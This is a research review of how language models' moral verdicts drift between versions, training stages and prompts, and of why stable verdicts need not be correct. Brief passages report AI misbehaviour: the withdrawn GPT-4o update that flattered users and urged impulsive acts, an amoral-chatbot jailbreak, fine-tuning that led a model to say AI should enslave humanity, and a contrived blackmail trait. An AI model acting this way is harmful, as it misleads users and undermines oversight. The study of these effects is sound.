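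The researchers tested GPT-5 through the alias gpt-5-chat-latest in early October 2025 and compared the results with those of SpiralBench, an existing benchmark that had used the same alias and opening messages in mid-August. The model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in August, but by October helpful behaviour was more common by a similarly large margin.

These ratios are based on GPT-5's grading. Human graders scored only the October conversations and gave a smaller margin of about 2.6 to 1. The study also did not measure how much two sets of conversations held on the same day would differ, and a small difference in an early reply can grow over 20 turns.

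Even so, chance is unlikely to explain a reversal this large. GPT-4o's results were about the same in August and October, and they would probably have shifted too if the simulated user or the grading had changed.

According to OpenAI's documentation, gpt-5-chat-latest points to the snapshot that ChatGPT currently uses, so the company had not promised that the model would stay the same. The comparison does not show whether the weights, the system prompt or something else changed. Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that safety testing is practically useless if the deployed model can behave differently the next day. GPT-4o stayed fairly steady over the same two months, and developers who need continuity can use a snapshot, although ordinary ChatGPT users cannot.

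The study measured flattery and delusion, not verdicts on moral scenarios. A chatbot that praises users and accepts their account of events will probably also clear them of blame more often. But a model can become less flattering without changing its verdicts on who was wrong, so a reversal in flattery does not establish a reversal in moral verdicts.

### An update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI confirmed one such change and its likely cause. On 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing the model's name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more eager to please, flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

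OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company was trying to improve the model's default personality and gave too much weight to short-term feedback. It trains its models using signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People may well approve of a reply that takes their side in an argument, even if they would be better off with one that doesn't. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

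OpenAI's account includes no tests on moral dilemmas. The update plausibly affected the model's answers to such dilemmas, since someone who asks whether they were wrong to question their girlfriend's tea is often hoping for reassurance. It is unknown how many verdicts the update would have changed.

The withdrawn version was one of several with the same name. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch. A study that reports only "GPT-4o in ChatGPT", without a date, could have used any of them.

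The episode was short enough for regular testing to miss. An evaluator who ran one round on 20 April and another on 5 May would have tested ChatGPT before the update and after its withdrawal. The two rounds could have given identical results, even though many people had asked the more agreeable version for advice in between.

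## Changes from one released version to the next

When a new version gives different verdicts, outsiders usually don't know which part of its training caused the change or whether the developer intended it.

### How training changes a verdict

Developers train a model in stages, and a change at any stage can alter its verdicts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. A version pretrained on more discussion of controlling partners might blame the narrator of the tea dilemma more often. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns to imitate suitable answers to example questions. If those answers usually avoid taking sides, the model probably will too.

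Preference training normally comes next. A person or another model picks the preferred answer from each pair of answers to the same question, and training makes answers like it more likely. The effect depends on how the two answers differ. If both clear the narrator and differ only in how well they are written, training on the pair changes the model's style but has little effect on its verdict.

Developers also write rules for how a model should behave, such as when it should give an opinion on a contested question. Revising these rules does not by itself change the weights. The new rules take effect when the developer uses them to write training examples or choose between answers, or adds them to the system prompt.

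### Following a model through its training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured how each stage after pretraining affects a model's answers to questions about values. They trained four small Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and saved checkpoints (copies of the weights) during training. Each checkpoint answered 550 questions five times at a temperature of 0.7. The questions covered 11 topics and included "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand, and agreement was 92%.

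Averaging these probabilities over all the answers on a topic gives *v<sub>t</sub>*(*s*), the model's average level of position *s* (support, neutral or oppose) at checkpoint *t*. This is similar to a stance, but it covers a whole topic instead of a single scenario. Drift magnitude is the change in that level from the start of a training stage, *t*, to its end, *t*′:

$$M_s = v_{t'}(s) - v_t(s)$$

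Drift time is the share of the stage's training steps that pass before the level comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point. If support rises from 0.30 to 0.45 over 1,000 steps and comes within the margin of error of its peak at step 90, the drift magnitude is +0.15 and the drift time is 0.09. Drift time means little when the magnitude is near zero, because a level that hardly moves is close to its peak from the start.

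Supervised fine-tuning moved the models' positions most, and it did so early. The researchers compared two public sets of training examples. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72.3% of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral. Alpaca contains model-generated examples, and 67% of its relevant answers were supportive. On immigration, training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised its neutral level by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training the same model on Alpaca raised its neutral level by only 0.01 and its support by 0.15. People use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so these shifts were side effects.

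The researchers then applied three common preference training methods: PPO, DPO and SimPO. The table shows how support changed after training on UltraFeedback, a popular public preference dataset.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal. That description seems fair for abortion but not for climate change, where SimPO's shift was larger than the shift Alpaca produced on immigration. Overall, preference training had less effect than fine-tuning, but the difference is smaller than the paper's summary suggests.

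The preferred and rejected answers in such datasets mostly differ in style or length and take similar positions. To test whether this explains the small shifts, the researchers had a larger model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. PPO penalises the model for moving away from its fine-tuned version, and weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts. A developer who changed only the training method could therefore release a version with different positions.

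The experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters and topics more political than the tea dilemma. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) reports a similar pattern in far larger models. The researchers applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The results were very close to those of the public versions, including on dilemmas that test whether an AI makes the wrong decision. The researchers warn that this may not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini. The comparison also cannot separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of pretraining, because both versions of each model had undergone pretraining and fine-tuning.

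### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early comparison of released versions, showed that a model's behaviour could change substantially within a few months. It tested the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.1. Two of the tests are relevant to moral judgement.

| | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
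|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers to 100 sensitive questions | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| The same questions with a jailbreak | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |

The jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, told the model to act as an amoral chatbot. GPT-4 became more cautious both with and without it. The small rise for GPT-3.5 amounts to six questions, so it is much weaker evidence of a change.

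The other test used 1,506 questions from American opinion polls. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of them in March and 22.1% in June, when it often replied that as an AI it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 answered nearly all the questions both times, but 27% of its answers changed.

Chen and colleagues also ran each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Subtracting the average, 4.9%, from the difference between versions leaves about 22 percentage points that random variation can't explain. Because each version's answers varied so little between runs, this is close to the share of questions on which the usual answer had changed. Few later studies of new versions report this run-to-run baseline. The polls covered many subjects, though, including whether the United States would become less important in the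 world, so the 22 points do not measure moral judgement alone.

A change in behaviour is not necessarily a loss of capability, though many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse, partly because of its results in mathematics and programming. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, but the June version had stopped working through the problem before answering, even when asked to.

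The same reasoning applies to the opinion polls. GPT-4's failure to answer in June shows that it had become less likely to state a view in that format, but not that its view had changed. The distinction matters less for GPT-3.5, which kept answering and gave different answers. It also makes little difference to someone who wants advice, who sees only the model's actual response.

### Moral judgement in later versions

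Few studies have tracked moral judgement itself from one version to the next. *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications* (Naser, 2026) did so for released versions of 14 models. According to Kaplan, neither this study nor the other outside studies of changing models reports how precise its measurements are. Without that figure, a small difference between two versions could be noise.

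*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) asked many models to choose whom a self-driving car should spare. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 snapshots dated from March 2023 to April 2024. The paper scores each preference by how much more often a model spares one kind of person than another, so 0.8 means a difference of 80 percentage points. The GPT-4o models mostly had stronger preferences than the earlier GPT-4 models. They favoured people who obeyed the law by 0.8, compared with 0.4 for humans, but favoured the young by only 0.2, compared with 0.5 for humans.

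Model size mattered as well as version. Most of the GPT-4o models, and the reasoning model o1, strongly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers. The smaller o1-mini was nearly neutral on that choice but almost always spared the larger group. Comparing GPT-4o with o1-mini would therefore show a large shift that comparing it with o1 would not. The study extends Takemoto's work, whose scenarios Oh and Demberg found to be unbalanced. If the study kept the same scenarios, some differences between versions could come from how strongly each version favours the first option.

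*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared models from most major providers on moral foundations, which are broad kinds of moral concern such as care, fairness and loyalty. More capable models had profiles that differed more from those of people. However, capability is not the same as release date, and comparing models across companies mixes differences between versions with differences between developers.

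### Four open families over three generations

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested whether safety and fairness scores for one generation of a model still apply to the next. They compared three successive generations of four open model families, Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. Each model answered the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, in three forms, at temperature zero. The last column gives the average change in score over the eight steps from one generation to the next, calculated from the paper's scores.

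| Benchmark | What it tests | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common false beliefs | 8.1 |
| BBQ | Answering questions about people without relying on stereotypes | 14.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Choosing between a more and a less stereotyped option | 4.5 |
| ToxiGen | Recognising toxic statements about groups | 6.4 |
| XSTest | Telling harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar | 6.5 |

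None of the benchmarks tests how a model judges a moral dilemma. ToxiGen comes closest, because calling a statement toxic is partly a moral judgement. BBQ and CrowS-Pairs measure fairness in a model's own answers, and XSTest is about when to refuse. TruthfulQA has little to do with ethics.

Over all five benchmarks, the average change was 8.00 points, and 47.5% of the changes were for the worse. Fan and colleagues also simulated three generations with the same underlying accuracy, and chance alone produced an average change of 2.22 points. This probably overstates the effect of chance, since an unchanged model at temperature zero would give nearly the same answers to the same questions. Some large changes were later reversed, as when Qwen's BBQ score rose from 40.7% to 65.0% and then fell to 43.0%.

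It is less clear that the models' judgement changed by this much. One of the three forms asked for some reasoning first, and the software recorded the last option letter in the reply as the answer, but the researchers limited replies to 64 tokens. A model that reasoned for longer could be cut off, and the software might then record a letter from the middle of its reasoning. The researchers also did not keep the individual answers, so changes that cancelled out in the scores cannot be counted.

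The generations differ in training data, fine-tuning and sometimes size. Size does not explain most of the change, because the average change was still 7.68 points between generations with the same number of parameters. Fan and colleagues did not try to separate the other causes. Doing so would require intermediate versions that the developers have not published. All the models have 12 billion parameters or fewer, so the 8-point change may not apply to the largest commercial models.

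### Political values in ChatGPT

Studies of political values cover more versions of ChatGPT, but they are not direct evidence about moral verdicts. A new version's answers could favour free markets more while its verdict on whether the narrator should have questioned the tea stayed the same.

Liu, Panwang and Gu ran more than 3,000 tests for *“Turning right”?* (2025), using the 62 questions of the Political Compass, an online questionnaire. Euronews (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 moved significantly to the right over time but stayed in the "libertarian left" part of the scale. As in Huang's study, the many repetitions are little evidence of how the models would answer other questions. According to PsyPost's *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically*, the researchers note that it is hard to isolate everything that could have contributed to the shift.

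*Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,000 answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, using dated versions of the models and several prompts. The newer models appeared less left-leaning, though they still gave progressive personality profiles.

An earlier comparison, *Identifying the sources of ideological bias in GPT models through linguistic variation* (2024), found the opposite shift on abortion, which is a moral question as well as a political one. GPT-4's answers were more liberal than GPT-3.5's in every language tested. A single left–right score can therefore fall while a model's answers on a particular moral issue become more liberal.

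### A trend that depended on the prompt

In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) reported a shift in moral judgement between two ChatGPT models. They asked GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini about the trolley problem and the footbridge dilemma, 1,000 times each. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever in 41.5% of replies and o1-mini in 99.2%. GPT-4o never advised pushing the man off the footbridge, while o1-mini advised it in 40.1% of replies. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT becomes more utilitarian as its capabilities grow, giving more weight to the best overall outcome, which here means saving five people even though one dies.

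The prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and asked for a yes or no and the number of deaths, without describing the scenario. More than a quarter of GPT-4o's replies gave no clear answer, and o1-mini refused to answer in a third of the footbridge runs. The low "yes" rates therefore partly reflect the many replies that gave no verdict.

Himmelreich repeated the study in March 2026 with 1,000 requests per model and dilemma. OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so he used o3-mini and o3 as the reasoning models and added GPT-4o-mini, a small model without reasoning. GPT-4o again advised pulling the lever much less often than the reasoning models, 30.3% of the time. But GPT-4o-mini, which is less capable than GPT-4o, advised pulling it 99% of the time. GPT-4o-mini was already available at the time of the original study, and including it then would have been enough to cast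 doubt on the trend.

He then varied the wording, with 100 runs for each combination. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

| Model | Trolley, original prompt | Trolley, scenario described | Footbridge, original prompt | Footbridge, scenario described | Footbridge, "morally permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
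| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

When the prompt described the trolley problem, GPT-4o approved of pulling the lever every time, and its difference from the reasoning models almost disappeared. A study that used only the original prompt would find a large difference.

The footbridge results are harder to dismiss. When the prompt described the case, only the reasoning models ever approved of pushing. Himmelreich concludes that this part of the original finding holds, with reservations. It fits poorly with the answers to the question about permissibility, where GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, approved most often. The results also don't show a steady trend towards utilitarian answers, since o3 approved less often than o3-mini on both wordings despite being newer and more capable. Four models and one dilemma are too few to show how reasoning affects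 moral judgements in general.

In the replication, the same GPT-4o snapshot answered "yes" to the original trolley prompt in 30.3% of runs on 5 March and 14% nine days later. The drop is too large to be chance, and Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filtering. Anyone who tests the old version one week and the new version the next could therefore mistake a change in how OpenAI serves the model for a difference between versions. As in paraphrase tests, mixing the requests avoids this problem. OpenAI's replies also include a code that identifies the server configuration. Himmelreich did not record this code but recommends that others do.

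### Telling intended changes from unintended ones

A developer may change a model's verdicts on purpose, for example by training it to stop condemning people for harmless choices. Other changes are side effects of training with a different aim. Kaplan cites earlier work in which training a model to write insecure computer code also made it say that AI should enslave humanity. The same code had little effect when the training examples presented it as educational. He also cites work in which fine-tuning on harmless examples weakened a model's safety training.

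Developers cannot always remove a side effect, even after finding the training stage that caused it. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* reports that removing examples of an unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. The traits it examines include negative emotion and, in a highly contrived test, blackmail. A new version can therefore keep a tendency that its developer tried to remove.

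Researchers cannot tell from a model's answers alone what its developer intended. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI probably added a stronger safety layer to GPT-4 in June 2023, which is plausible but a guess. *Identifying the sources of ideological bias in GPT models through linguistic variation* attributes the biases that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share to their training data, and GPT-4's more liberal answers to OpenAI's later filtering. But the two models also differ in size and training data, so the difference in their answers could have other causes. Pfeffer and colleagues warn of "unintended side effects", but comparing two models' answers cannot show whether OpenAI intended the differences.

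To separate intended from unintended changes, outsiders would need several kinds of information from the developer:

| What the developer publishes | What outsiders could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The behaviour rules for each version, dated before release, with the changes marked | Which changes in judgement the developer wanted |
| Verdicts from the old and new versions on the same scenarios, with several forms and repeated runs | Which verdicts changed by more than random variation |
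| The same results after each stage of training | Which stage caused a change |
| The system prompt and filters used in each test | Whether a change came from the weights |
| Access to both snapshots for a few months | Whether the published results are right |

A developer has to set the rules before seeing the results, because otherwise it could describe any shift as intended. Suppose a developer announces that its next version will give more weight to adults' choices about their own health. If the new version blames the narrator of the tea dilemma more often, the change fits the announcement. If it also becomes more tolerant of lying to friends, that change was probably a side effect. This comparison doesn't establish whether either change is an improvement.

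Fan and colleagues ask only that developers publish the exact checkpoint and test date with each score. That would stop people from applying an old result to a new version, but it would not reveal why the score changed. Results from each stage of training would help more, though developers may be reluctant to publish them because they could show competitors how the training works. Even then, some cases would remain unclear, because a developer may intend a general rule about respecting adults' choices without having considered what it implies for someone who asks their girlfriend whether she is sure about the tea.

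## Stable answers and correct answers

Self-disagreement, flip rates and drift all measure how much a model's verdicts differ from one another. Checking whether a verdict is correct requires a standard outside the model, and in ethics people disagree about what that standard is and whether one exists.

It is easiest to start with a case whose answer few people would dispute. A nurse accidentally gives a patient the wrong dose and reports the mistake at once. Nearly everyone would call the report acceptable. Suppose four models judge it ten times each:

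| Model | Verdicts in ten runs | Stable? | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Acceptable" 10 times | Yes | Yes |
| B | "Wrong" 10 times | Yes | No |
| C | "Acceptable" 9 times, "wrong" once | No | Usually |
| D | "Acceptable" 3 times, "wrong" 7 times | No | Usually not |

Model B answers "wrong" to every question, so its verdicts stay the same when questions are repeated or paraphrased. It scores 50% on a test where half the acts are acceptable, about the same as random guessing, and 100% on a test that contains only wrongdoing. Observed agreement and chance agreement are both 100%, so the formula for Cohen's kappa divides zero by zero, which is a warning sign.

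An evaluator who looked only at stability would rate B as highly as A, and both above C. Most people would rather take advice from C. But C cannot be right every time if the question has one right answer, because its verdicts differ.

### What disagreement proves

Inconsistency therefore does prove something about correctness, provided that the question has one right answer and both forms really ask the same question. Suppose a researcher puts each scenario to a model in two equivalent forms and asks for one of two verdicts. Let *d* be the share of scenarios on which the verdicts differ, and *w* the share on which they match but are both wrong. Each scenario where the verdicts differ contains exactly one wrong answer, and each shared error contains two. There are two answers per scenario, so the share of wrong answers is

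$$\text{error} = \frac{d + 2w}{2} = \frac{d}{2} + w$$

Since *w* cannot be negative, at least *d*/2 of the answers are wrong. If 48 of 200 scenarios flip, at least 48 of the 400 answers are wrong, or 12%. The researcher can calculate this without knowing the correct answer to any scenario. The bound also holds with more than two possible verdicts, because at most one of two different verdicts can be right. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the point of view, 24.3% of verdicts flipped, which implies an error rate of at least 12% if one accepts that the retold posts raise the same moral question.

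Agreement gives no such bound. When *d* is zero, as it is for models A and B, the error rate is *w*, which can be anything from 0 to 100%.

Repeated runs of one form can give a stricter lower bound on the error rate than *d*/2. If a model gives one verdict in 70% of runs and the other in 30%, two runs will disagree 42% of the time, so *d*/2 is 21%. But at least 30% of the model's answers must be wrong, whichever verdict is right.

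### When voting makes a model less accurate

Majority voting makes verdicts steadier, but it makes them more accurate only if the model is right more often than not. A model that is right in 40% of single runs is right in only 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 35.2% of three-run votes. Larger votes do worse still:

| Runs per vote | Chance that the vote is right | Chance that two votes disagree |
|---|---|---|
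| 1 | 40% | 48% |
| 3 | 35.2% | 46% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 43% |
| 11 | 24.7% | 37% |

A developer who tracked only the last column would think that voting was helping.

The effect is easier to measure in science than in ethics, because science questions have an answer key. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested majority voting on 198 hard problems with two small models. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for the first model and 65.7% for the second. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for the first and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the second, because large gains on a few problems outweighed small losses on many.

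High agreement does not rule out error either. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives in all 15 random samples and also when it always picks the likeliest token. Detectors that look for variation between samples will miss these errors. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), one such detector scored 0.88 on errors that varied but 0.46 on self-consistent ones, where guessing would score 0.5. The same paper cites a test in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. Agreement was still informative in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026). When agreement was highest, the majority answer was right more often than a single answer, but only 42 to 83% of the time.

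Moral scenarios rarely have an answer key, and checking an answer with a different company's model is unreliable because models can share mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, though it compared them on only 46 questions. The paper adds that some of these questions may be flawed, so the models may have been right and the answer key wrong.

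### Whether there is one right answer

The *d*/2 bound assumes that the question has one right answer, and philosophers disagree about how often moral questions do. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. Relativists hold that a moral claim is true or false only by the standards of some culture or person. A realist or a relativist could also hold that some dilemmas have no single right answer.

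| Position | Can opposite verdicts both be right? | What a flip between equivalent forms shows |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Not if the case has a definite answer | At least one verdict is wrong |
| Relativism | Yes, by different standards | At least one verdict is wrong by any single standard that settles the case |
| Some dilemmas have no unique solution | Either choice may be defensible | Possibly no error, depending on what the question asks |

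A relativist can accept that a model should judge a marriage custom differently for users in two countries. But if the user, language and case stay the same and only the order of the options "yes" and "no" changes, it is hard to see why the relevant standard would change. The model may have switched standards at random, but then the user should at least be told which standard each verdict is based on.

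When a dilemma has no unique solution, whether varying answers are mistakes depends on the question asked. Suppose two patients with exactly equal claims need the only available kidney. A model that picks the first patient in one run and the second in another has made no mistake. But if the question is "Would it be wrong to give the kidney to the first patient?", the correct answer is no, and a model that says "yes" in half its runs is wrong in those runs.

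The philosopher J. L. Mackie rejected the realist's premise. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes his view that values "are not part of the fabric of the world" and argues that moral pluralism leaves AI systems without an agreed benchmark to imitate. Someone who agrees with Mackie will not call any verdict objectively correct, but could still object to a model whose advice depends on the order of the options, since nobody's values concern the order in which a prompt lists them.

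### When variation can express uncertainty

A researcher who asks a model the same question a hundred times and gets a 70 to 30 split can interpret the split as uncertainty about the case, but someone who asks once gets a single answer and can't see the split.

Answering at random also reduces accuracy. Suppose "acceptable" has a 70% chance of being right. A model that gives each verdict in proportion to its chance of being right will be correct 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while one that always says "acceptable" will be correct 70% of the time. A model can express its uncertainty better by saying in every run that the conduct was probably acceptable but the case is close, because that answer is stable and gives the user more information.

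Random choice is better justified when two people have equal claims, because a coin toss gives both the same chance. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), presented in June 2026, tested whether models would take that option. In each case, two patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependants needed the same kidney. The researchers gave each model 14 such pairs, 60 times each, at a temperature of 1.

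When they had to choose a patient, people went against their group's most common choice in 17.3% of answers, while the models went against their own in only 0.2 to 6.2%. When they could also choose to flip a coin, people did so throughout the scenarios, but most models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin more often than the other models, but still much less often than people. Replacing the coin flip with "I need more information" or "Both patients deserve the kidney" usually made little difference.

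The 17.3% is weak evidence of human hesitation because it mixes disagreement between people with uncertainty within each person. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that many users would query the same deployed model and so receive its spread of answers. The coin option tests indecision more directly, but people may choose it for other reasons. Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, reports Hosseini's suggestion that people may be indecisive because they do not want to accept agency. A coin toss could therefore express a wish to avoid responsibility as well as a judgement that the claims are equal.

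A model could be decisive without having settled preferences. When the researchers described patient B before patient A, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in 5 of 14 pairs (36%). Only about 6% of its repeated answers had gone against its most common choice, so repetition alone would have made its preferences look much firmer than they were.

Training on human decisions made several smaller models more willing to flip a coin, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient. They also failed to flip a coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. A model that flips more coins is therefore not necessarily better at judging which cases are close. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) similarly found that, in everyday dilemmas, models matched human judgements where people largely agreed but did not reproduce the range of views where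 people disagreed.

### Changing for a reason

A model should sometimes change its verdict. In the tea dilemma, moving the conversation from Monday to Tuesday should make no difference. But if the girlfriend had asked the narrator to check with her before she had caffeine, the case for "acceptable" would be stronger. If she had asked the narrator never to mention it again, the case would be weaker. A model that gave the same verdict in all four versions would look perfectly stable, but it might have ignored the new facts.

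*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* tested for this failure with 30 short scenarios. The researchers altered the meaning of each by changing a few words, sometimes a single letter. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both sets ten times. The instructions told both people and models that some behaviours would seem strange and that the odd words were not errors.

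| Change to the scenario | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release "wrongfully" → "rightfully" convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" → "shave" him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| "Took a shortcut" → "ran" on a marathon course in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Volunteering at a "runaway" → "fallout" shelter | 3.01 → 2.24 | 3.79 → 3.85 |

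The marathon is the clearest failure, because GPT-4o-mini rated running in a race to win it as almost the worst thing possible. Unchanged ratings are a failure only if the moral meaning changed, and in a few scenarios it hardly did. Volunteering at a fallout shelter is still generous, and driving one second out of the way for a friend instead of an hour is still kind. The human ratings are also imperfect. People gave a positive rating, 1.76, to helping a man in a wheelchair "into" a busy intersection, perhaps because some read it as "across".

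The changes moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.25 for Centaur. The correlation between ratings of the original and reworded scenarios was 0.54 for people and 0.99 for GPT-4o-mini. An evaluator who mistook these scenarios for paraphrases would have ranked GPT-4o-mini as the most reliable of the four models. The evidence of a difference from people is weaker for Llama and Centaur. Their correlations did not differ significantly from people's after correction for multiple tests, although a separate analysis found that the wording affected both models differently than it affected people. All four models are old, and newer ones may well respond more to the changed words.

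A higher flip rate between versions of a model can also reflect an improvement. If a developer corrects a model that used to condemn a harmless habit, the correction will raise the flip rate.

### Training for consistency

A model can also become more consistent without making better judgements. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue well about moral dilemmas, on the premise that better arguments would lead to better judgements.

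The study used 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature, including *Les Misérables*. In each, two duties conflict, and a logic program checked that a character could fulfil either duty but not both. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism, and wrote eight answers per perspective. It then judged every pair of answers in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training made the model more likely to produce arguments like the winning ones. The reward depended only on how good the model found the arguments, and nobody told the model which duty should prevail.

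The researchers then tested the model on three existing benchmarks:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places, ambiguous scenarios | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator from both parties' perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the way the user frames the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

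The first two rows show a more decisive model. It used "must" and "should" more often, hedged much less, and more often kept its verdict when the options changed order. The other rows show no matching improvement in judgement. The model still sided with whoever told the story in nearly half of cases, was more easily swayed by questionable assumptions in users' questions, and did slightly worse on the fables, the only one of the three benchmarks with clearly correct answers.

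The paper suggests that a model trained to reach verdicts may accept the premises in the prompt because that is the easiest way to reach one. An experiment without training fits this explanation. When the researchers put four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt, only 2.1% of its verdicts depended on option order, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases. It also sided with both parties less often, in 26.8% of cases, so the measures did not all change in the same direction.

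These results come from one small model, and the researchers trained each set-up only once. Two variants of the training, one with artificial dilemmas and one that also rewarded the hidden reasoning, likewise made verdicts steadier without improving judgement. The framing scores are less certain because the model itself and a larger one from the same family assigned them, and no human checked them. Both sets of scores showed a rise in acceptance but often differed on individual replies.

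### The same verdict for different reasons

A model can also give the same verdict every time but support it with different reasons. Suppose it always clears the narrator of the tea dilemma. In some runs the reason it gives is that asking might have spared the girlfriend an anxiety attack, and in others that asking left the decision to her. These reasons would favor different verdicts if the narrator hid the tea instead of asking, because hiding it might also prevent the anxiety but would take the decision away from her. The model's consistent verdict on the original dilemma is therefore not enough to predict its verdict on the hidden tea.

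MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a study in which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered two moral questionnaires, one about abstract values and one about concrete cases. Within each questionnaire, the models' answers were about as consistent as people's. But the values the models endorsed explained only 1 to 10% of the variation in their judgements of the cases, compared with 17 to 38% for people. In another study MINT Lab reviews, models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before giving a verdict, and more to consequences when they explained the verdict afterwards.

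Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, asked three models to reason in four steps before giving a verdict. For each step, a separate model divided 100 points among five ethical theories according to how much the step drew on each. The theory with the most points changed between consecutive steps 55 to 58% of the time, and it stayed the same throughout in only 16 to 18% of the answers.

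This switching is not necessarily a fault. The prompt asked for different things at each step, including an evaluation from multiple perspectives. Over a whole answer, the points were also spread almost evenly across the five theories, so a small difference could change which theory led. Switching was only weakly linked to accuracy. Answers that kept one leading theory matched the benchmark's verdict 63.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for answers that switched at every step. For Llama, the answers that switched did slightly better. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, requiring the step-by-step reasoning to use a single theory lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 53.4%.

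Models resisted pressure more often when their reasoning had been steadier. Huang and colleagues tried to talk models out of 120 verdicts by appealing to emotion, authority or consequences. They succeeded with 68.3% of the verdicts whose reasoning had kept one leading theory and 88.3% of those whose reasoning had switched at every step. This result does not show that the original verdicts were right, or that the models were wrong to abandon them.

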